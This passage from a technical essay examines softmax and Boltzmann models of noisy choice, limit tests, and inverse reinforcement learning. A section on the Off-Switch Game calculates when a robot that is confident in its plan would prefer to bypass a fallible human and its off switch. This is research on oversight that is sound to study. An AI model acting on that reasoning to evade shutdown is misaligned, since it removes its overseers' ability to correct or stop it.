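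M equilibrium, which Goeree and Louis introduced in 2021, relaxes QRE's assumption about beliefs. According to Friedman and Mauersberger, it requires players to choose better actions more often than worse ones, but their beliefs about each other need only rank their own actions in the same order as correct beliefs would. In Ochs's game, a player 1 who expects left 60% of the time when the true figure is 30% still ranks up above down, so M equilibrium allows this mistake, which QRE rules out.

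Goeree and Louis showed that M equilibrium and regular QRE permit exactly the same behaviour when all the noise that each theory allows is included. An experimenter therefore cannot tell from how often players choose each action in a single game whether their beliefs are correct, as QRE assumes, or only roughly right. To find out, the experimenter has to ask the players what they expect their opponents to do.

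## How much a correct limit can count for

A limit test checks whether a new model gives the same result as an established theory at an extreme parameter value. The softmax rule, the free-energy rule and QRE each pass such a test under suitable conditions, and each has its own proof. But for a single agent, one short argument proves that the softmax and free-energy rules pass, along with a great many rules that nobody would seriously propose.

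### One proof for every bounded penalty

Suppose an agent chooses p, the probabilities of its actions, to maximize

Σ p(a)U(a) − τΩ(p),

where τ is a positive number and Ω is a penalty that depends only on p. Suppose also that Ω always lies between two fixed numbers, L and H. The agent could have decided always to take the best action, a*. Since it chose p instead, p must score at least as well:

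Σ p(a)U(a) − τΩ(p) ≥ U(a*) − τΩ(a*),

where Ω(a*) is the penalty for always taking a*. Rearranging gives

U(a*) − Σ p(a)U(a) ≤ τ(Ω(a*) − Ω(p)) ≤ τ(H − L).

The left-hand side is the expected utility the agent loses by not maximizing. It is at most τ times the range of the penalty, so it goes to zero as τ does.

For the softmax rule, τ is 1/β and the penalty is Σ p(a) log p(a). The penalty ranges from −log(n), when all n actions are equally likely, to 0, when one action is certain. The loss is therefore at most log(n)/β, which is also the bound for the free-energy rule with a uniform default.

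The proof uses only the penalty's range, so the penalty need not represent deliberation or any other real burden on the agent. It could be the probability that the agent avoids the worst action. With utilities of 2, 1 and 0, that agent always takes the worst action when τ is above 2 and the best one when τ is below 2. It maximizes perfectly at positive values of τ below 2, whereas the softmax rule never does so at any positive τ.

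The theorem's conditions fail for the free-energy rule when its default excludes the best action, because the penalty for taking that action is then infinite. The theorem also requires the agent to control everything that p describes. The model that weights whole trajectories does not meet this requirement, so it fails the limit test.

Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, prove a version for plans with many steps. They multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and apply the penalty at every step. The discounted penalties add up to between L/(1 − γ) and H/(1 − γ), so the agent loses at most τ(H − L)/(1 − γ). With ten actions, β = 5 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 46 for the entropy penalty. That is fairly weak if each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, since the maximum total discounted reward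 is then 100. Bringing the bound below 1 requires a β of about 230.

Geist and colleagues want to analyse learning algorithms, many of which use entropy or KL penalties to improve exploration and robustness. A result that covers a whole class of penalties is ideal for that purpose. But the theorem cannot help us tell which penalty describes a person, because its conclusion is the same for all of them.

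### Five rules with the same limit

The table compares five rules on a choice between options worth 2, 1 and 0. Each rule has one noise setting, adjusted so that the agent picks the best option 75% of the time.

| Rule | Noise setting | Option worth 2 | Option worth 1 | Option worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | β = 1.33 | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| Independent normal noise on each utility | standard deviation 0.93 | 75% | 21% | 4% |
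| Fixed-rate random error | picks at random 37.5% of the time | 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Quadratic penalty | β = 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Worst option whenever it errs | errs 25% of the time | 75% | 0% | 25% |

The quadratic penalty is half the sum of the squared probabilities, and Geist and colleagues discuss it as an alternative to entropy. The last rule is contrived, and nobody has proposed it as a model of people. All five rules become perfect maximizers as their noise goes to zero, and all five are equally accurate here, but the worst option's share ranges from zero to a quarter.

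The quadratic rule also gives any mistake probability zero when β is 1 or more, because it then always picks the best of these three options. Researchers turned to noisy models to avoid this problem.

### Does β count samples?

A better reason to believe in the softmax rule would be a process that produces it. Ortega and Braun suggest sampling, with β as the number of options that the agent draws before keeping the best one. Their theorem for finite sets of options bounds how far this differs from the free-energy rule. For any whole number β, the two procedures' probabilities for any option differ by at most

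exp(−(β − ξ)δ),

where ξ and δ are positive constants.

The theorem needs a correction because its constants must depend on the utilities. Ortega and Braun state that they depend only on the distribution from which the agent draws. Take three options that the agent is equally likely to draw, worth 0.002, 0.001 and 0. The best of 20 draws is the top option 99.97% of the time. The softmax rule at β = 20 picks it only 34% of the time, because such small differences in utility barely change its probabilities. As the number of draws grows, the stated bound goes to zero, but we can keep the two procedures this far apart by shrinking the utilities further. The constants must also depend on the free-energy rule's default distribution, for a similar reason.

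With that correction the theorem is true, but even its exponential rate doesn't require the two procedures to be similar in any real way. Suppose the best option is worth at least Δ more than any other. The free-energy rule's chance of missing it is at most a constant times exp(−βΔ). If the agent draws the best option with probability m each time, it misses it in all β draws with probability (1 − m)^β. Both probabilities shrink exponentially as β grows, and the difference between the two procedures on any option is no larger than the bigger of them, so it shrinks exponentially too. The contrived rule would satisfy the same theorem if it picked the worst option with probability exp(−β), even though it involves no sampling.

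With utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and uniform sampling, the chances of missing the best option are:

| β, or number of draws | Best of β draws | Softmax rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 3 | 30% | 5% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 0.0045% |
| 30 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The difference between the columns goes to zero, as the theorem requires, but their ratio grows from 2 to more than 50 million. At three draws, the agent picks the best option 70% of the time and the softmax rule picks it 95% of the time. Lowering β to 1.14 makes the softmax rule match the 70%, but it then picks the worst option 7.2% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the agent.

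The match can be exact for one utility, U(x) = log F(x), where the agent draws from a continuous range of options and F(x) is the probability that a single draw is worse than x. The probability density of the best of m draws is proportional to the original density times F(x)^(m−1), which is the free-energy rule with the sampling distribution as its default and β = m − 1.

Here the utility of an option depends only on its rank. An option better than 99% of the others is worth 0.095 more than one better than 90%, whatever the prizes are. A person's utilities would have to follow this pattern for β to correspond exactly to the number of draws. Even that is not enough when there are only a few options. With three equally likely options, no fixed set of utilities reproduces the distributions of both the best of two draws and the best of three, whatever the values of β.

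Ortega and Braun mention a more convincing process for choices between two options. Psychologists often model such choices as a random walk, in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two bounds. If the evidence drifts at a rate proportional to the difference in utility, the choice probabilities follow the softmax rule exactly, with a β that grows with the distance to the bounds. Because this match holds at every β, evidence that people decide this way would support the softmax rule at the temperatures researchers use.

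### What passing the test is worth

Suppose we think ten rules are equally likely to describe someone's choices, and then learn that nine of them have perfect maximization as their limit. Even if we are sure that the right rule has this limit, the probability of each of the nine rises only from 0.10 to about 0.11. In general, if the rules with this limit had a combined probability of s beforehand, we divide each one's probability by s. When modellers only propose rules that they have built to have this limit, s is 1 and the probabilities stay the same.

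The odds between two surviving rules stay the same for any s. Someone who thought the softmax rule a thousand times more plausible than the contrived rule before checking the limit should still think so afterwards, but the limit is not evidence for that judgement.

Errors at a finite temperature are much more useful. Suppose we know that a person picks the best of the three options 75% of the time, and in 20 mistakes they choose the middle option 16 times and the worst option 4 times. These counts rule out the quadratic rule, which never picks the worst option at this level of accuracy, and the contrived rule, which never picks the middle one. They favour the softmax rule over fixed-rate random error by about 47 to 1, but over normal noise by only about 1.2 to 1. Telling softmax from normal noise would take far more data, or choices with other utilities.

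### When a model fails

Failing a limit test is often more informative than passing. In the limit, the trajectory model predicts that the agent takes the long-shot gamble every time, which shows that the model treats luck as partly under the agent's control. The same fault affects its predictions at finite β, but it is harder to notice there because a noisy agent sometimes gambles anyway.

But a correct model of a person can also fail to become perfect maximization as β goes to infinity. If the walker overestimates the chance of rain, a correct model would still predict in this limit that the walker takes the umbrella by mistake, because the mistake is not random. If we required every model to become perfect maximization, we would have to reject this one.

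A modeller can avoid this by adding a second parameter for how far the walker misjudges the forecast. The model then reduces to the classical theory when the misjudgement is zero and β is infinite. The economist Matthew Rabin recommends building models this way in *An Approach to Incorporating Psychology into Economics* (2013). He calls for "portable extensions of existing models", in which one value of a parameter gives the old theory and other values give the new psychological assumption. The models should also make sharp predictions (power) and apply in many settings (scope). His companion article, *Incorporating Limited Rationality into Economics* (2013), describes the aim as incremental improvement that tries to keep the breadth and precision of the older theory.

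The benefit is that data can then measure how far people depart from the old theory, and in which direction. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, fit a version of cumulative prospect theory, a leading model of choice under risk, to how people valued 25 gambles. The model gives a prize of z a value of z^α and replaces the probability p of the larger prize with a weight

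w(p) = ηp^γ / (ηp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

When all three parameters equal 1, the person values each gamble at its average payout. The estimates were α = 1.02, η = 0.6 and γ = 0.5. The estimate of α was close to its classical value, but the probability weights were far from theirs. With these estimates, people treat a 5% chance of the larger prize as if it were 12% and a 95% chance as if it were 72%.

Here the classical values lie in the middle of the possible range, so each estimate could have fallen above, below or at the classical value. The softmax rule has its classical value at the edge of the range, at infinite β. If someone chooses a worse option even once, the estimate of β must be finite. A finite estimate therefore shows that the person departed from maximization, which we already knew, but it cannot show that they lean towards one kind of mistake.

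Rabin's argument is a good reason to build models that contain the classical theory, because they are easier to compare with it. He does not claim that containing the classical theory makes a model likely to be right. If it were enough, he would not also need to demand power and scope.

### The correspondence principle

Physicists also expect new theories to recover old ones. Einstein's mechanics gives nearly the same predictions as Newton's at speeds far below that of light. In 1971 the philosopher Heinz Post defended a general version of this requirement, known as the correspondence principle, which says that an acceptable new theory should reduce to its predecessor where tests had confirmed the predecessor.

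Newton's theory had passed many tests at low speeds, so a replacement had to explain why it worked there. Nobody has tested expected utility theory on agents at infinite β, because no such agents exist. If the theory succeeds anywhere, it is probably in easy choices, where one option is clearly better. In the experimental games that Fudenberg and colleagues studied, players chose a typical action 86% of the time if it paid more than every alternative whatever the other player did, and 3% of the time if it always paid less than some alternative.

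Post's principle therefore suggests a different test, in which the noise setting stays fixed and the choices get easier. Suppose we multiply the utilities of 2, 1 and 0 by ten. The softmax rule at β = 1.33 now errs about twice in a million choices, and normal noise and the quadratic penalty also make errors very rare or impossible. Fixed-rate random error and the contrived rule still miss the best option 25% of the time, so this test distinguishes them from the other three rules, which the zero-temperature limit does not do.

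The softmax rule can also fail this test, as it did with a fixed β per dollar when Laury and Holt raised the stakes.

Critics doubt that theories have to meet Post's requirement. In 1981 Larry Laudan argued that successful new theories often have not preserved their predecessors as limiting cases, so preservation cannot be a general condition of progress. Thomas Kuhn had argued earlier that even when the old equations reappear in a limit, their terms no longer mean the same thing.

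Kuhn's point has a fairly close parallel here. In expected utility theory, the sizes of utility differences determine which gambles a person prefers. Under the softmax rule, they also determine how reliably the person chooses. In the zero-temperature limit they no longer affect reliability, and the rule makes the classical predictions. Evidence that a utility function predicts preferences well is therefore not evidence that it can predict both preferences and reliability, and the reversals that Apesteguia and Ballester found for risk-averse people are a case where it cannot.

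### What a model rules out

A model can contain the classical theory and still be trivial, as Haile and colleagues showed for QRE with unrestricted noise. To tell a trivial extension from a useful one, we need to know how much behaviour the model excludes.

Fudenberg and colleagues measure this by simulation. The analyst states some weak background conditions, for example that people value a gamble more when its prizes are larger. A computer generates many random patterns of behaviour that satisfy these conditions and fits the model to each. For each pattern, the analyst divides the model's remaining error by the error of a naive rule with no adjustable parameters. The average of these ratios is the model's restrictiveness. It is 0 for a model that fits every pattern perfectly and 1 for a model that never does better than the naive rule.

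A second measure, completeness, is the share of the possible improvement over the naive rule that the model achieves on real data. A good model should score high on both measures, meaning that it fits what people do and would not have fitted most things they might have done.

Fudenberg and colleagues calculated both measures for models of two tasks. In one, people stated how much each of 25 gambles was worth to them. In the other, people played 466 games with three actions per player, and the models predicted how often players chose each action.

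| Model | Free parameters | Restrictiveness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles: prospect theory | 3 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| Gambles: probability weights only | 2 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| Gambles: curved value function only | 1 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| Games: cognitive hierarchy | 1 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| Games: softmax reply to random play | 1 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Games: cognitive hierarchy with softmax | 2 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

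All three gamble models contain the naive rule of valuing a gamble at its average payout, but they vary widely in how much else they allow. The softmax model's 73% is more impressive than prospect theory's 95%, because on random data the softmax model removes only about 7% of the naive rule's error, compared with about 71% for prospect theory.

This is good evidence for the softmax rule at finite β, and it doesn't depend on the limit. In fact, the model has the wrong limit, because it assumes that each player responds to an opponent who picks every action equally often. As β grows, the player settles on the best reply to that assumed opponent, which may not be the best reply to the real one. In Ochs's matching pennies game, player 1 would always choose up. If we had required every model of games to reach a Nash equilibrium in the limit, we would have rejected the softmax model that did so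 well in these games.

The result also doesn't rule out other kinds of noise. A fixed-rate error rule has only one parameter to fit across all 466 games, so it would probably be very restrictive too. To choose between it and the softmax rule, we would have to compare their completeness.

Restrictiveness depends on which random patterns the analyst treats as conceivable. When Fudenberg and colleagues slightly varied the distribution of random valuations, prospect theory's restrictiveness ranged from 0.17 to 0.41, and on a set of gambles with three outcomes it was 0.50. These scores are useful for comparing models on one task, but a score has no meaning apart from the task and the background conditions.

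*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) adds that a theory usually comes with some idea of which parameter values are plausible. The study draws these values from distributions based on earlier literature, instead of fitting them to the data being predicted. The theories' formulas excluded little behaviour, and the plausible parameter ranges excluded most of what remained. With values drawn this way, prospect theory kept 66% of the completeness it had when fitted, expected utility theory kept 85%, and disappointment aversion, a rival theory, kept 3%.

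The corresponding commitment for the softmax rule would be for the modeller to state a range of β, in fixed units of utility, before seeing the choices. The limit theorem cannot supply this range, because it describes the model at one extreme value of β that any sensible range for people would exclude.

### A guarantee that holds only in the limit

Researchers sometimes prove that an AI system will behave well if the human it works with is perfectly rational. This guarantee may not hold, even approximately, for a human with a high β, although the softmax rule approaches perfect rationality as β increases. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) provides an example.

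A robot tries to maximize a human's utility but is unsure what that utility is. It has a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the plan and let the human either allow it or press the off switch. The human knows what the plan is worth.

If the human is perfectly rational and the robot defers, the plan goes ahead only when it is good, so the robot never does worse by deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad. In that case, the robot learns from the human's decision whether the plan is good.

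Suppose the robot is 80% sure that the plan is worth +1 and otherwise expects it to be worth −1. Acting at once is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A softmax human makes the right decision with probability r = 1/(1 + exp(−β)) in both cases. Deferring is therefore worth 0.8r − 0.2(1 − r) = r − 0.2, which gives:

| β of the human | Human decides correctly | Value of deferring | Value of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
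| 0 | 50% | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 1.39 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| ∞ | 100% | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Deferring is better than acting only when r is above 0.8, that is, when β is above log(4) ≈ 1.39. The human's reliability has to exceed the robot's confidence. A robot that is 99% sure needs a human with a β above 4.6, and one that is 99.9% sure needs a β above 6.9. Deferring is never worse than acting at infinite β, whatever the robot believes, but at any finite β a sufficiently confident robot will prefer to bypass the human.

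A robot loses little by deferring to a nearly perfect human. At β = 5, a robot that is sure its plan is good loses less than 0.007. But the robot chooses the option with the larger value, so even a tiny difference can determine whether it leaves the off switch alone. Its choice can therefore switch from one option to the other even as the value of deferring approaches its limit smoothly.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work out the trade-off for a softmax human and a robot whose uncertainty about the plan follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Let π be the probability that the human allows the plan. The advantage of deferring over the robot's next best option is

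σ²β × E[π(1 − π)] − |μ| × P(the human overrules the robot),

where E[π(1 − π)] is the average of π(1 − π) over the robot's beliefs. The first term is the benefit of the human's knowledge, which is larger when the robot is less certain. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. When μ is 0, the robot has no best guess to protect, so deferring is best at every positive β.

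These results also depend on how the human errs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and kinds of irrationality. It finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics and describes the normal and softmax assumptions as typically unrealistic.

The difference can be large when one outcome is very bad. Suppose the plan is worth +1 with probability 0.8 and −20 otherwise. Acting has an expected value of −3.2, so the robot should either defer or switch itself off. A softmax human with β = 1 blocks the plan 27% of the time when it is good, but allows it only about twice in a billion times when it is bad. Deferring is then worth 0.58. If the human instead errs 27% of the time regardless of the stakes, deferring is worth −0.49 and the robot should switch itself off.

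Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch. A toddler is unlikely to become more careful with the switch when the car is on a motorway, although the softmax rule would predict this.

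## Inferring a demonstrator's rewards

Although the human's errors only made the robot's task harder in the off-switch game, errors can also help an observer in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) measure how strong people's preferences are. This is because, under the softmax rule, people make a mistake less often when it matters more to them. In the zero-temperature limit, people make no mistakes, so the observer loses this source of information.

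### What mistakes reveal

An observer who assumes perfect maximization learns very little from behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that a constant reward makes every action optimal, so a reward of zero everywhere explains whatever the person does. Ng and Russell acknowledged that many rewards fit the same behaviour when they introduced the problem in 2000. Ruling out constant rewards helps only a little, because if a walker takes the umbrella every day, taking it could be better by 0.01 or by 1,000.

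The softmax rule gives the observer more to work with. For any two actions a and b,

β × (U(a) − U(b)) = log(P(a)/P(b)).

If the walker takes the umbrella 90% of the time, the reward gap is log(9) = 2.2 if β = 1 and 0.22 if β = 10. The observer can compare gaps without knowing β. If someone picks tea over coffee 90% of the time and coffee over water 99% of the time, the gap between coffee and water is 2.1 times the gap between tea and coffee, whatever β is. But if the walker takes the umbrella every time, there is no finite estimate, because a larger gap always makes these choices more likely.

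Suppose the true gap is 1 and the observer knows β. By the standard large-sample formula, estimating the gap with a standard error of 0.1 takes roughly this many choices:

| β | Share of mistakes | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 40,000 |
| 1 | 27% | 510 |
| 2.4 | 8.3% | 230 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 600 |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 22,000 |

For this gap, a β of about 2.4 is the most informative. At a lower β the choices are mostly noise, and at a higher β mistakes are too rare to give a good estimate of the gap.

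Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove an extreme version of this in *Human irrationality*. In some choices between two actions, a perfectly rational person's behaviour reveals nothing about which of many possible rewards they have, while the exact softmax probabilities of a Boltzmann-rational person's choices identify it. This happens, for example, when every possible reward favours the first action and the observer wants to know by how much.

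The observer gains this information only if people's mistakes follow the softmax rule. If a person picks the better option 90% of the time regardless of the stakes, an observer who assumes softmax would wrongly conclude that the person cares as much about umbrellas as about seat belts.

### Rewards now and rewards later

In a plan with many steps, the log-odds of choosing one action over another depend on the difference in their long-run values, which include both the immediate reward and what follows. Suppose a patient with β = 1 goes to 90% of their dental check-ups. The long-run value of going is then 2.2 higher than that of skipping. The patient may enjoy the visits. But if the patient values healthy teeth next year at 10 more than neglected ones and has a discount factor γ of 0.9, the future adds 9 to the value of going relative to skipping, so the immediate reward for going must be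 6.8 lower than for skipping.

Watching what the patient does afterwards does not settle the question. Cao and colleagues show why for the causal entropy model. Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. They prove that exactly one reward makes π the model's policy and v its value function:

R(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a)v(s′).

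We can check that this reward works by adding the discounted future value γ Σ P(s′|s,a)v(s′) to it, which gives the long-run value Q(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s). With this Q, the causal entropy formula for V(s) gives V(s) = v(s), because the probabilities π(a|s) add up to 1. The formula for P(a|s) then gives P(a|s) = π(a|s).

The observer can therefore choose v freely. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 unknown rewards but only 30 independent choice probabilities, so 10 numbers remain undetermined, one for each state.

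In the environment where the observer watched the patient, this freedom is harmless because all the compatible rewards rank plans in the same order. They differ by potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Over a whole plan, the discounted additions cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, which is the same for every plan.

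Reward functions that explain the same behaviour can predict different behaviour when the environment changes. If someone invents a pill that keeps teeth healthy, a patient who enjoys dental check-ups will keep going, while one who goes only to keep their teeth healthy will stop. This ambiguity is a serious problem for IRL researchers, who want rewards that still apply in new situations.

A similar ambiguity arises when an action's outcome is random. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* allows the reward to depend on the outcome as well as the action. Behaviour then reveals only the average reward over outcomes. For example, a gamble that gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing can't be distinguished from one that gives 1 whatever the outcome, unless the probabilities change.

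An observer can often separate immediate rewards from future ones by watching the same person in a second setting. Suppose the dentist offers a visit that has no effect on the patient's teeth. The patient who enjoys visits still goes 90% of the time, but the one whose immediate reward for a visit is 6.8 lower than for staying home goes about once in 900 invitations. Cao and colleagues prove that two settings can determine the reward up to an added constant, provided that the reward is the same in both and the discount factors or the effects of actions differ in the right way. But if the settings are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated choice probabilities can cause large errors in the reward.

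A known deadline can replace the second setting if the reward stays the same over time and the person can reach enough different states. At the last step, the person's choice depends only on the immediate reward and the final payoff, which the observer must know.

If no reward fits both settings, the observer learns that the model is wrong. The observer can never learn this from a single setting if the policy gives every action a positive probability.

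### A reward for every policy

The formula above shows that the causal entropy model can fit any such policy perfectly. The rule that IRL papers usually call Boltzmann rationality can too. Under this rule, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ*(s,a)), where Q*(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then continuing optimally.

To prove this, start from any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and set

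Q*(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s)

V*(s) = the largest Q*(s,a) in state s

R(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a)V*(s′).

These values satisfy the Bellman equation for the reward R. When γ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so Q* is the optimal long-run value under R. Applying the softmax rule to Q* gives π. As with the free-energy rule, a perfect fit in one environment is therefore no evidence for the model. Even if the person misjudges the odds or plans only two steps ahead, the observer can always find a reward under which the mistake looks like a preference.

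Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who does not fix the behavioural model, which they call a planner. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects the two, since a planner can ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour. At least three strange accounts fit a walker who takes an umbrella on wet days: the walker may want nothing and act out of reflex, may care only about doing exactly what they do, or may hate doing exactly that and always choose what they hate most.

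Observing the walker in a second setting cannot rule these accounts out, because each can also match whatever the walker does there. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a robot does on the walker's behalf, its loss under some possible reward is at least half the largest loss any policy could incur under any reward.

Choosing the simplest account does not reliably identify the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any account that reproduces the behaviour must contain enough information to describe it, and the three strange accounts need only a few more instructions, so they are among the shortest available. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner also takes only a few instructions, so simplicity cannot distinguish what people want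 from its opposite.

These results hold for programming languages in which the extra instructions are short. Armstrong and Mindermann support the further conjecture that the sensible account is longer than the strange ones by pointing to how detailed human biases are. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account would have to specify by how much.

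The observer needs assumptions that do not come from the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and argue that people must share some of them because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

The softmax rule with a positive β is one such assumption, and it is strong enough to determine how the person ranks plans. Requiring β to be positive rules out the reversed account. An approach with a weaker assumption is to ask people to pursue a goal the observer already knows, and to learn the planner from what they do. This works only if people adopt the assigned goal and plan for it as they would for their own.

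Another approach starts with a planner close to softmax and uses data to learn how the demonstrator departs from softmax. Armstrong and Mindermann considered an early attempt promising, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that Shah and colleagues had significant practical difficulties when they tried to learn planners in 2019.

### How wrong the model can be

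Any planner simple enough to use will be somewhat wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) examines how much this matters. Suppose the demonstrator follows one behavioural model and the observer assumes another. The observer sees the demonstrator's exact policy and infers some reward that would produce it under the assumed model. The assumed model is robust to this mismatch if every reward the observer could infer is equivalent to the true one.

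Skalse and Abate use two meanings of "equivalent". Under the weaker one, both rewards have the same optimal policies. Under the stronger one, both rewards put all policies in the same order from best to worst, which matters when a robot has to choose between imperfect plans. Their results are:

| Assumed model | Mismatches tolerated for the same optimal policies | Mismatches tolerated for the same ordering |
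|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None, and the ordering can be wrong even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any model that gives every action a positive probability and makes the optimal actions the most likely | Only a wrong β |
| Causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong β |

The optimality model cannot recover the full ordering of the options because the demonstrator's choice depends only on which option is best. Utilities of 2, 1 and 0 lead to the same choice as 2, 0 and 1.

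Boltzmann rationality does better. Suppose a person with utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for three options follows the fixed-rate error rule and picks them 75%, 12.5% and 12.5% of the time. A softmax observer correctly identifies the best option but concludes that the other two are equally good. If the best option were unavailable, a robot acting on this conclusion would have no reason to choose the second-best option over the worst.

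A wrong β does not cause this problem because it multiplies every inferred gap by the same number. The ranking of options and gambles stays the same, although the inferred strength of the preferences is wrong.

An observer who assumes one softmax model can infer the wrong preference from a demonstrator who follows the other. Suppose again that a driver has three routes, two of which start on the same road, and that the separate route is better than either of the others by 0.5. At β = 1, a causal entropy driver takes the separate route only 45% of the time, because the probabilities of the other two routes add up on the shared road. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the shared road is the better choice.

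These definitions treat small and large errors alike, so in 2024 Skalse and Abate replaced them with a distance between rewards. To compute it, they remove the parts of each reward that do not affect the ordering of policies and rescale what is left. The distance is 0 if two rewards give the same ordering and 1 if they give opposite orderings. A reward of zero everywhere is 0.5 away from any reward that prefers some policies to others. A model is ε-robust to a mismatch if the inferred reward is always within ε of the true one.

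They prove that when behaviour differs even slightly from the assumed model, no continuous model, including both softmax models, can guarantee a distance below 1. In some of the examples behind such a result, the wrong inference does little harm. Someone who values tea 0.001 more than coffee picks tea 50.025% of the time at β = 1. If the figure shifts to 49.975%, the observer infers the opposite preference. The distance between the two rewards is 1, but this person loses only 0.001 in reward when served the wrong drink.

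Large differences in what people want can also produce very small differences in behaviour. With utilities of 10, 0 and −10 and β = 1, a person picks the best option more than 99.99% of the time. Swapping the other two utilities changes no choice probability by more than 0.005 percentage points. A robot that gets their order wrong and later has to choose between those two options could leave the person 10 units of utility worse off. At β = 2, the largest change in probability from the same swap is about 20,000 times smaller. The closer a demonstrator is to perfect maximization, the more the observer has to rely on extremely rare choices to learn anything except which option is best.

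### Slightly wrong discounting and probabilities

Skalse and Abate's 2024 theorems show that a nearly correct discount factor need not lead to nearly correct conclusions, contrary to what they expected in 2023. If the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, none of the three standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5, provided that actions affect what happens next. The same is true if the observer is wrong by any amount about the probabilities of actions' outcomes.

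This can happen with the dental patient. Suppose the observer assumes γ = 0.90 when the patient's true discount factor is 0.89. One reward function that fits the patient's behaviour assigns 1,000 to healthy teeth next year and −897.8 to the visit. With the assumed discount factor, going is worth 0.90 × 1,000 − 897.8 = 2.2, which matches the log-odds. With the true one, it is worth 0.89 × 1,000 − 897.8 = −7.8. A robot that plans with these rewards and the true discount factor would therefore cancel the patient's check-ups, even though the patient almost always goes.

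An observer's mistake about probabilities can cause a similar reversal. Suppose a person's choices show that a gamble is worth 1 more than nothing, and the observer believes that it pays off 10% of the time. Under this belief, a reward of 910 for winning and −100 for losing fits the choices, since 91 − 90 = 1. If the gamble really pays off 9% of the time, these rewards make it worth −9.1.

In both cases the inferred reward contains two very large terms that nearly cancel. The behaviour doesn't rule out such a reward, but an observer who expects moderate rewards would never choose it. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the set of possible rewards may avoid these failures, as long as the true reward is in the set.

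A wrong list of options can also seriously distort the inferred rewards, as in the example of the ten buses. Skalse and Abate cite Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), who found that the effect is sometimes catastrophic.

### Simulated demonstrators with biases

Theorems about guarantees leave open how large the errors usually are. Chan and colleagues measured them in simulations, where they knew the true reward. They created biased demonstrators by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. Some planned only a few steps ahead, some overestimated their luck or their control over events, and some cared mostly about the best moment of an experience.

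In one set of tests by Chan and colleagues, the observer watched the demonstrator take up to 30 steps in small random environments and had to identify the true reward among 64 candidates. The observer was scored by the probability it gave to the true reward. When the observer knew the demonstrator's bias, some biased demonstrators were more informative than perfectly rational ones. For every type of bias except a distorted sense of gains and losses, at least one strength of the bias improved the inference.

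A simulated driving task shows why. The observer had to tell apart four possible rewards, some of which put more weight on speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged much the same way under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing. A driver who planned three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake when the reward put enough weight on speed and merged otherwise, which gave the observer about half the information it needed.

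When the observer instead assumed a softmax demonstrator with β = 10, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour. Chan and colleagues found that this wrong assumption worsened the observer's inferences far more than the differences between biases did.

In an example from their grid world, a large reward is far away and a small one is close by. A demonstrator who looks at most four steps ahead never considers the large reward and walks to the small one. The softmax observer infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one. If the large reward is actually worth 3 more, then, ignoring discounting and accidents, the softmax model at β = 10 puts the odds against this walk at exp(30) to 1, or about ten trillion to one. After a single demonstration, the observer assigns almost no probability to the true rewards, and each further demonstration makes the error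 worse.

An observer who knew the type of bias but misjudged its strength often still did better than the softmax observer. So did an observer who confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a short planning horizon and steep discounting.

### Assuming too much rationality

Part of the damage in those simulations may come from the value of β rather than the softmax rule itself. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, by Ghosal and colleagues, examines what happens when the observer assumes the wrong β and whether estimating β from data helps.

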